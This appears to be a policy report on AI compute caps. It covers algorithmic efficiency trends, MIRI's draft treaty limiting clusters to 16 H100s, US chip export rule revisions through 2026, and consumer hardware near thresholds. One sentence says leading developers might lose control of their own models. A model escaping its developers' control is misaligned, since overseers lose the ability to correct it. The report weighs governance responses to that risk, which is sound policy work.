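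Two works from December 2025 suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. It describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a trend line over time through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold each year. A subjectively weighted average implies a 60-fold annual reduction, or a halving every two months. The paper forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

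Epoch AI's essay cites published estimates of yearly improvement in initial training that range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training compute secret, and popular tests become too easy within a few years, so researchers have to fit trend lines to only a few models. Some of these lines imply an implausible 30,000-fold improvement a year. Statistical models avoid some of this noise but need assumptions. A paper by the same writer assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower.

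A simple check also casts doubt on the high figures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient. The author doubts that algorithmic changes alone could explain such a gain and attributes much of it to better data. Comparing GPT-3 with a recent OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute suggests progress of two- to fivefold a year.

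MIRI's figures describe "catch-up" progress, or how much less compute it takes over time to match an earlier model. This is the kind of progress that matters for a cap on small clusters, but it may depend on leading developers continuing to advance, because small models can be trained on the output of a larger "teacher" model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If an agreement stopped companies from training better teachers, catch-up progress would probably slow, although developers could still distill existing large models.

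Some innovations also help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the basis of today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern continues at larger scales, small clusters gain less from such innovations than the largest ones. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the 2 × 10²³ that 16 H100s can perform in a year.

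### How soon the cap reaches home computers

An RTX 5090 gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's processing power. The table shows how quickly a cap would fall below one H100, and then below one gaming card, if regulators lowered it to hold effective compute constant.

| Yearly improvement | Cap after one year | Below one H100 after | Below one RTX 5090 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's and MIRI's intervals) | 8 H100s | 4.0 years | 6.2 years |
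| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 5.3 H100s | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 6-fold | 2.7 H100s | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.6 H100s | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI's forecast) | 0.8 H100s | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's higher estimate) | 0.3 H100s | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest rate, the cap would take a little over six years to reach a gaming card on sale today, and it would reach faster cards sooner. The uncertainty about algorithms therefore affects when this happens more than whether it does. MIRI reaches the same conclusion in its draft. It expects that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, doubts that governments could monitor them, and considers such monitoring morally undesirable in any case.

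However, when the cap reaches a gaming card, that card can only do what 16 H100s can do now, which MIRI regards as a minimal risk. At threefold yearly improvement, it would take about 11 years before a one-year run on a single RTX 5090 matched the largest training runs so far, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At tenfold yearly improvement, it would take a little over five years. A regulator could therefore let small operators become somewhat more capable for several years before having to decide what to do about home computers.

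### Choosing the new number

Regulators could avoid repeated revisions by writing the limit in effective compute, for example as "10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency", much as pensions are indexed to prices. Pistillo and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Under the estimates above, an index that assumed twofold yearly progress would set the 16-chip cap at two H100s after three years, while one that assumed 50-fold progress would set it at less than a thousandth of an H100. An index would also not account for changes in the danger itself, such as those from better protective measures.

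Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a panel of experts that regularly tests models on a broad range of abilities. The panel could lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. It would rely on measured results instead of a forecast, but could act only after someone had trained the more efficient model. Such tests are also still imprecise, so Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor legal training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could see how capable the resulting models were, which would provide some of the evidence.

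Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the training and cluster limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Aarne and Petrie point out that no technical mechanism could force a new threshold on a country that makes its own chips. They expect governments to keep renegotiating the numbers.

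For national laws, Pistillo and colleagues suggest letting an agency issue a new threshold and collect public comments afterwards. They also recommend regular reviews. A survey of American agencies found that they were more likely to conduct these reviews if they had a clear deadline, such as one every five years.

### Restricting research

MIRI would rather slow algorithmic progress than keep lowering the cap to compensate for it. Its draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would classify restricted work as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if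 it did not advance general capabilities.

MIRI is concerned about sudden algorithmic improvements as well as gradual ones. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold. After another invention of that size, a 16-chip cap would have to fall to about two chips to stay as strict, and regulators might not know about the invention right away. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that no limit on chips would help.

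MIRI wants an agreement that can last for decades, which would require the restrictions to work extremely well. Algorithms could improve by no more than about 15% a year if the 16-chip cap is to stay above one H100 for 20 years while holding effective compute constant. Even if the restrictions achieved a considerable slowdown in algorithmic progress, from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the cap would fall below one H100 in less than seven years.

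MIRI thinks that enforcement may be possible because few people do the most important work. It estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to progress. Inspectors could interview these researchers and track where they work, and governments could reward whistleblowers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know at least the technical basics of AI. Legal penalties would deter most of them, but might not stop a government from secretly employing a few hundred.

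If most of the recent progress came from better data, as Epoch AI suggests, restricting algorithms alone would leave the larger source untouched. MIRI's definition of AI methods does include selecting and generating training data. But companies also clean and organise data for many harmless purposes, and inspectors might struggle to tell which of that work would improve a general-purpose model.

MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The main precedent it cites for doing so is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company discovered it. American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

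### Governing the moving frontier

Aarne and Petrie question whether a threshold has to hold capabilities constant. Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times as much computing power as a group with 16, and the ratio stays the same if a new algorithm makes both three times as efficient. Aarne and Petrie expect the developers with the most computing power to stay ahead and to use their better models to develop defences. Governments could then concentrate on the most advanced models and worry less about how much it costs to reproduce older capabilities.

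How well this works depends partly on how much warning the defenders get. Suppose the laboratory trains a model with a dangerous ability in a one-year run. The small group can do the same once algorithms have become 6,250 times as efficient:

warning time in years = log 6,250 ÷ log (yearly improvement)

The result is about eight years at threefold improvement, just under four at tenfold and about two at 60-fold. If defenders needed five years to replace vulnerable equipment in power stations, they would finish in time at the threefold rate but not at the tenfold rate. Lowering the cap from 16 H100s to eight would give defenders surprisingly little extra time, about eight months at the threefold rate and less than four at the tenfold rate.

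There may be no warning if someone publishes or steals the laboratory's model, because the small group could then skip the training. Aarne and Petrie rely here on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which they expect to help keep the weights of powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. These proposed secure components would let a chip prove or enforce compliance with rules. But they could not retrieve models that are already public, and many of the 50 to 100 models that MIRI counted above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 are public.

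The defenders also need a defence that works. Computer security fits the argument fairly well, since a better model can find a flaw before attackers do and a software company can send the fix to millions of computers. MIRI argues in its draft that biological weapons may be different, because an attack could be cheap and protection against it infeasible. Even in computer security, MIRI expects a dangerous period when some AI systems can attack critical infrastructure that others have not yet secured.

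Neither side measures how often attackers would have the advantage. Aarne and Petrie's position is harder to establish than MIRI's, because it requires adequate protection against every catastrophic technology within a small group's reach, whereas MIRI's argument holds if defence fails against just one. But Aarne and Petrie do allow for error, since they would tighten the limits on unmonitored clusters if models trained or run on them proved more dangerous than expected.

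The argument also assumes that the leading developers can keep advancing. MIRI's draft would prevent this, because its ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would also apply to the laboratory with 100,000 H100s. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s could reach the same limit in about two years. The laboratory would still have its older models and far more chips to run them on, but it could not use those chips to train a much better model for defence. Restrictions on research are therefore much more important to MIRI's draft than they would be to an agreement that let the leaders continue under supervision.

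MIRI wants to stop the leading developers because they might lose control of their own models. If that happened, the largest developer would be the source of the danger, and its lead would not protect anyone.

### Reasons to loosen a limit

Better safeguards can justify a higher limit. Pistillo and colleagues argue that regulators could raise or abolish a threshold once adequate protection exists, or once models of that size have proved safe. For example, a limit that exists mainly because small models could help someone attack hospital computers loses much of its purpose once hospitals have secured those computers. MIRI sets a stricter condition for ending its agreement, requiring both years of demonstrated success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions and controls on misuse.

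Reliable monitoring is another reason. Aarne and Petrie would allow larger clusters of chips without flexHEGs if governments proved good at overseeing them. In MIRI's draft, owners of more than 16 H100s must keep them in declared facilities because today's chips are not secure enough for remote monitoring. The draft estimates that suitable security mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and retrofitting existing chips another one or two. After that, a university with 20 H100s might be able to keep them in its own building. The threshold could stay at 16, but exceeding it would be much less of a burden.

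Regulators can also make exceptions for particular uses without raising the general limit. The technical body MIRI proposes could permit supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving cars or medical technology.

Ordinary products may also grow past an old threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in training by 2017, but more than 200 had by the time they wrote. A reporting rule at that level would once have covered a couple of unusual projects but would now need a large staff to administer. A limit on chips can likewise come to cover ordinary desktop computers as they become faster.

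But this growth makes a rule more burdensome without making the hardware safer. A desktop computer that reaches the limit in five years will run better algorithms than the data-center chips regulators had in mind when they set it, so it may be able to do more harm. Raising the limit for all chips would also free data-center hardware that nobody intended to exempt. Exempting only desktop computers would avoid that, if regulators could stop companies from buying them in bulk and linking them together.

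## How thresholds have been revised since 2022

BIS has revised the US rules on AI chips about ten times since October 2022, but it has changed the processing thresholds in the control list only once, in October 2023. The other revisions changed which buyers need a licence, how officials judge applications, or which other goods the rules cover. In 2023 the press expected updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). BIS has since issued about three a year.

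The US government has cited national security as a reason for both tightening and loosening its rules. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) strengthened export controls to impair China's ability to make advanced chips, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The next month Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), argued that a worldwide licence requirement would keep the most advanced AI technology from adversaries. A year later, under President Trump, BIS relaxed its policy towards China and called this necessary to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI.

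| Date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS sets its first limits on AI chips, covering processing power and links | Tighter | To counter China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the link test, adds performance density and requires licences for more countries | Tighter | To close loopholes and keep the controls effective, according to Mondaq |
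| April 2024 | BIS corrects and clarifies the 2023 rules | Little change | To make the rules clearer |
| December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory as a separate item | Tighter | To impair China's production of advanced chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule requires licences worldwide | Tighter, but never enforced | To protect advanced AI technology while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor |
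| January 2025 | Foundries must presume that advanced chips are controlled | Tighter | To protect national security and help foundries comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security |
| April 2025 | BIS stops sales of the H20 and MI308 to China by letter | Tighter | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | The rule would stifle innovation and strain relations with other countries |
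| July–August 2025 | The government allows H20 and MI308 sales again | Looser | Part of a trade truce with China |
| January 2026 | BIS considers licences for China for chips up to about the level of the H200 and MI325X | Looser | To secure the benefits of US leadership in AI |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter in practice | To stop foreign adversaries from using US computing power, according to Holland & Knight |

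Seven of these revisions tightened the rules and three loosened them. The direction changed even under the same president, as the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again within months. BIS mostly responded to evasion, the state of China's chip industry and trade negotiations. None of the stated reasons refers to a measured change in what AI models can do with a given amount of computing power.

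The same threshold can also have very different effects under different licence policies. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, but Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS presumed approval for those not under a US arms embargo. A Saudi company that applied for H100s could therefore expect approval, while a Chinese company that applied for the same chip could expect denial.

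### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule kept the existing thresholds but changed the licensing requirements for chips above them. Exporting the most powerful chips to any country would require a licence, with easier terms for 18 allied countries and quotas for many others. Small orders, such as those from universities, would not need a licence. The rule also introduced BIS's first controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models.

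NVIDIA called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would stifle competition without improving security. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before that deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule pending its formal repeal, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS did not announce a replacement, and the older controls on China stayed in force. It also warned that supplying chips to a foreign data center that trained models for Chinese companies could be a "red flag".

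Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took 18 months. Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* describes how data centers multiplied in the meantime in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. Nobody can know how much of this the rule would have prevented. It would at least have given BIS a chance to review large shipments to Indonesia, where INF Tech leased 2,304 Blackwell chips, but BIS might have approved them within the country's quota. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 is narrower. It requires licences for particular data centers and countries, and no longer controls model weights.

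### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS turned this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse any application to sell China a chip of this class. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the second figure is the chip's total memory bandwidth.

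The exporter also has to meet a list of conditions, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) sets out:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- The sale does not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau come to no more than 50% of the quantity that the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
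- The buyer screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and no military or intelligence user gets access.
- An independent American laboratory tests the chips before every shipment and confirms their specifications.

The 50% volume limit is measured against US shipments, so if NVIDIA has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can ship 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total. Morgan Lewis writes that exporters may count either units or total performance, while Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the limit in terms of aggregate TPP. The two methods give the same answer for a single product. If BIS added up TPP across different products, however, 100,000 B200s sold in the United States would allow about 114,000 H200s to be sold in China.

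The laboratory test checks what the chip can do, but not who will use it. It also exposes the chips to a 25% tariff, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they must be imported into the United States for testing. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes this route from Taiwan through the United States to China.

The change covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to resell the chips to China from a third country or to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Singapore.

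### Two limits drawn around two chips

Both limits fit the H200 and AMD's MI325X closely:

| | H200 | MI325X | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | about 20,900 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,800 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s | 6,500 GB/s |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit and about 8% below the bandwidth limit. A limit meant only for the H200 could have been a quarter lower. NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the TPP limit.

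The tariff's ranges fit the two chips even more closely. According to Mayer Brown, the tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, or with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. The H200 falls in the first range and the MI325X in the second. A chip with a TPP of 19,000 and a bandwidth of 5,500 GB/s could qualify for a licence without falling under the tariff. The figure of 21,000 therefore reflects which products officials wanted to allow rather than how much computing power is dangerous.

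### The arguments over the rule

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". The administration also pointed out that the chips were generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Another argument was that bans had pushed China to develop its own chips. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told Trump and several senators in December 2025 that restricting his company would only benefit firms such as Huawei, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

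Critics answered that the H200's age didn't matter because it was still better than any chip China could make in quantity. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), lawmakers and witnesses at a House hearing on 14 January doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that American chips could greatly help its AI and military ambitions. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that private Chinese companies pass the benefits on to the military.

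John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, disputed the evidence about Huawei in a letter of 12 December 2025, which the Straits Times summarises in *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He wrote that Huawei's recent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies, and that its next chip would probably be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories. He also thought total computing power mattered more than the performance of each chip.

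Much of this dispute is about whether China would come to depend on American chips if it could buy them. The Congressional Research Service notes that China already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms improve. Events in 2026 support that view. Chinese officials reportedly told companies to buy the H200 only if necessary, so the sales could hardly make China dependent on NVIDIA. If Beijing wants a domestic chip industry regardless of US export policy, refusing licences also does less to encourage one than Huang suggests.

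### What BIS has licensed and what has arrived

BIS approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million exporters had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). For comparison, the Commerce Department had projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

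Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approval for 272,000 of the chips. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Being on the list does not by itself bar a company from buying chips, but Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether BIS had seriously reviewed the applications.

Far fewer chips have arrived than BIS approved. None had arrived by May. In July Kessler told Congress that the number was "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. In the quarter to 26 July, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's data-center revenue, and the company blamed opposition from Chinese regulators, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片*. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, but that figure covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation, known as Hopper, according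 to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number that BIS had approved.

Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At the same prices, they would be worth at least $18 billion, far more than NVIDIA's reported sales. Both figures can be right only if NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of these chips as sales to Chinese customers, or if other sellers supplied them.

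On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason. The small number of deliveries is weak evidence that the rule's conditions work, because Chinese regulators and later NVIDIA itself limited shipments. If Beijing had welcomed the chips, BIS's approvals would have let in more than four times Huawei's projected output for 2025.

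### A fixed lag behind the best US chip

The January limit is a fixed number, and someone will have to decide when to change it. One method is to let China buy whatever the United States had a certain time ago:

limit in year t = performance of the best US chip in year (t − lag)

The United States has not adopted such a formula, but officials have reasoned this way. In November 2026 Trump suggested China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. BIS would have to raise its TPP limit from 21,000 to more than 36,000 to allow the B200.

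Chipmakers can manipulate a limit more easily if it measures a chip's lag in generations rather than years. Tom's Hardware placed the H200 one generation behind NVIDIA's best chips when Trump approved it. Less than a year later, The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* placed the same chip two generations behind, because NVIDIA had introduced its Rubin chips. A company that wanted to sell an older chip could therefore release its successor sooner, or give a modest upgrade a new generation name.

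### The rolling technical threshold

In August 2025, Moolenaar, on behalf of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies sell China chips at most marginally better than the best chip China made at a commercially relevant scale. US intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and BIS would set new limits for the measures it already uses, such as TPP and memory bandwidth.

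The letter does not define "marginal". Suppose it means 10% above Huawei's Ascend 910C. IFP's comparison with the H200 implies that the 910C has a TPP of about 12,000 and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 GB/s, so the limits would be about 13,200 and 3,520 GB/s. The H200 would exceed both. The H20 would be far below the TPP limit, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s would exceed the bandwidth limit, so NVIDIA could not sell it either.

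Moolenaar rejected limits based on American chips, such as selling China the fourth-best US chip or one with half the performance of the best, because American technology advances faster than China's. Suppose a limit starts 32% above China's best chip, as the H200 does. If the performance of the American chip that sets the limit doubles in two years and China's best chip improves by 20%, the limit would be 120% above the Chinese chip. A rolling threshold tied to China's best chip would keep the margin at 32%.

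The proposal would also cap China's total computing power at 10% of the US total, to prevent what the letter calls "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". BIS would add up the chips China makes and imports, and refuse licences that would take the total over the cap. The letter puts American deployment in 2025 at about 14 million AI chips. If every chip is counted as equal, which is crude, the cap would have allowed China 1.4 million. Subtracting Huawei's 200,000 leaves 1.2 million American chips. The 879,000 that BIS later approved would have fitted under the cap, but not the 3.4 million that exporters requested.

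However, this sum leaves out rented and smuggled computing power. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from foreign data centers and another 7% from smuggled chips. Under this forecast, if the chips that BIS counted came to 10% of the US total, China's actual computing power would be about 16% of the US total. The November 2026 rule may reduce the rented share, but BIS would still need to count what remained.

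In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang proposed a much looser standard, under which the United States would always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. The first condition amounts to a delay for other countries, but Huang doesn't specify its length. The second would be met even if China had 90% of America's computing power, nine times Moolenaar's cap.

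### Renegotiation by an international body

Aarne and Petrie's report on flexHEGs suggests a third method, in which governments keep renegotiating the limits. An international body could meet regularly, examine what current models can do with a given amount of computing power, and agree on a limit for all members. Because the limit would not depend on the best American or Chinese chip, the body could raise or lower it.

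This is the least predictable of the three methods. With a fixed lag of two years, NVIDIA would know in 2026 what it could sell in 2028, and its customers could plan accordingly. With a rolling threshold, companies would know the method in advance but not the result, which depends on intelligence reports they cannot read. An international body can announce only the date of its next decision in advance.

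A fixed lag is the fastest method in routine cases because nobody has to decide anything, but it works poorly when something unexpected happens. For example, a formula that covered only TPP would not have reflected the growing importance of memory bandwidth for reasoning models. A yearly assessment could account for such changes, but up to a year late. BIS took about that long to deal with the A800, although it stopped the H20 at once by writing to the companies. An international body would probably be slower than a national agency unless it had an emergency procedure, such as the 30-day power in MIRI's draft.

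### Lobbying and disagreement

Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025, and Trump announced the H200 decision five days later. Financial Express describes the policy as the result of months of lobbying by Huang, though the timing does not prove that the meeting settled the matter. A formula would leave fewer decisions to lobby over. Companies would lobby mainly over the length of the lag when Congress or BIS first set it, and then over exceptions.

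Under a rolling threshold, American chipmakers would have a reason to exaggerate Huawei's abilities, since a stronger Huawei chip would let them sell better chips. Huawei would have the same reason if it wanted its Chinese customers to get better American hardware, though it would also face more competition. The dispute over how Huawei obtained its best chip shows that even an existing product leaves much room for argument. An international body would face lobbying through each member government, and the governments might trade a chip limit for concessions on something else. The US made a bargain of this kind when it approved H20 sales during trade talks.

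The United States can apply a fixed lag or a rolling threshold without China's consent, but its own institutions may disagree. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress review chip exports as it reviews arms sales and would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Another bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would require BIS, for at least 30 months, to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those already permitted. It would also require 30 days' notice to Congress before any rule change. Such a freeze would be very predictable, but it would only postpone the choice of the next threshold.

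China can respond too. It has kept out chips that the United States was willing to sell, and its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures after the November 2026 rule. China had not yet retaliated a week later, when it extended a pause on its own export restrictions on minerals used in chipmaking. Under an international agreement, it could object by voting against a new limit.

### Which way the number moves

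A fixed lag raises the limit whenever American chips improve, and a rolling threshold raises it whenever Chinese chips improve. The rolling threshold could fall if Huawei's next chip were worse than its current one, but that would be unusual. A rising limit makes sense for a country that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because its own chips improve too.

A limit meant to contain dangerous capabilities may have to fall rather than rise, mainly because better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models. If a limit on chips doubles over two years while algorithms improve threefold each year, a chip at the new limit can do as much effective training as 18 chips at the old one. An international agreement that copied either export formula would therefore loosen its restrictions faster than its numerical limit rose.

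The limit needs to fall as algorithms improve. If the old limit stays in force whenever members of an international body cannot agree on a new one, a government that wants weaker restrictions only has to block every proposal and wait. Members could instead schedule reductions in advance, for example by a third each year, and require a vote to cancel one. A cap of 16 H100s would then fall to about 11 after one year and seven after two unless members voted otherwise. A government that found the schedule too strict could still leave the agreement, and its threat to leave would be credible if it made its own chips.

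## Consumer hardware near the thresholds

A limit that falls every year will eventually cover home computers, and one gaming card is already above a US threshold. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, assuming sparsity. The dense speed is half that, so the card's total processing performance (TPP) is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. US controls apply to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose.

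The card's TPP score of 6,704 is 42% of the H200's, but its speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is only about a fifth of the H200's. The two ratios differ because NVIDIA's gaming cards run at half speed in the 16-bit mode that developers mostly use for training, while TPP counts only the format with the highest score.

### Where current products fall

The table compares the RTX 5090 with NVIDIA's DGX Spark (a small desktop computer for AI work), a 2024 MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip, and a typical phone. Most figures come from the makers' specifications. The laptop's TPP is an estimate because Apple doesn't publish the speed of its graphics processor. The phone's TPP assumes an AI processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

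| | RTX 5090 | DGX Spark | MacBook Pro (M4 Max) | Phone (ballpark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 6,704 | 2,000 | about 900 | about 280 |
| Memory capacity | 32 GB | 128 GB | up to 128 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 546 GB/s | 51 GB/s |
| Fastest link | PCIe, 128 GB/s | network port, 25 GB/s | Thunderbolt, 15 GB/s | Wi-Fi or mobile network |
| TPP of 4,800 (any chip) | over | under | under | under |
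| TPP of 1,600 (data-center chips only) | over | over | under | under |
| 1,400 GB/s (Intel's reported notice) | over | under | under | under |
| 600 GB/s link test of 2022 | under | under | under | under |
| Number that exceeds 16 H100s in MIRI's draft | 38 | 11 | 11 | 81 |

The gaming card has by far the most processing power and the fastest memory, but the desktop and the laptop have four times as much memory. A threshold on processing power or memory bandwidth would therefore affect the gaming card first, while a threshold on memory capacity would affect the other two first.

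As the last row shows, the memory limit in MIRI's draft agreement makes sense only if its definition of an AI chip excludes most consumer devices. If every processor counted, an office with 11 of these laptops or a lecture hall with 81 phones would exceed the limit.

The DGX Spark avoids the US chip thresholds because NVIDIA sells it as a desktop computer. The strictest paragraph of the US rules would apply to a chip with the same TPP if it were marketed for data centers and its die were smaller than about 338 mm². Laptops are also approaching the thresholds. Apple says the graphics processor in its M5 chip, released in October 2025, is more than four times as fast at AI work as the one in the M4. A fourfold increase in the M4 Max's graphics performance would raise its TPP to about 2,700, and a laptop with that chip would then stay outside the rules only because it isn't marketed for data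 centers.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centers

US rules treat consumer chips differently from data-center chips. Consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt, and sellers of those at 4,800 or more may be able to use a licence exception.

The November 2024 version of BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out two exceptions. NAC applies to exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Neither exception covers a chip that its maker designed or marketed for data centers and that reaches the limits of the strictest paragraph, so an RTX 5090 qualifies but an H200 does not.

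To use NAC, the exporter needs a written purchase order and has to notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. The notice includes the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed the chip. BIS then either confirms the exception or tells the exporter to apply for a licence. One notice can cover repeated shipments to the same customer, up to the quantity and value listed in it.

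The NAC exception works for a Chinese film studio that wants 200 cards, but it is hardly practical for retail sales. According to BIS's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, each notice may name only one end user, and a distributor may not be a party to it. Gamers normally buy their cards through distributors. Read literally, the rule would require a company to file 10,000 notices to supply 10,000 Chinese gamers. That probably explains why NVIDIA designed weaker cards for China instead of using the exception.

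The other exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice. BIS extended it to transfers inside China in April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Once an RTX 5090 has entered the country legally, its owner can usually resell it there without telling BIS. Both exceptions exclude most sales that need a licence because of the buyer or use, so a seller who knows that the cards are for a blacklisted company can't use either exception.

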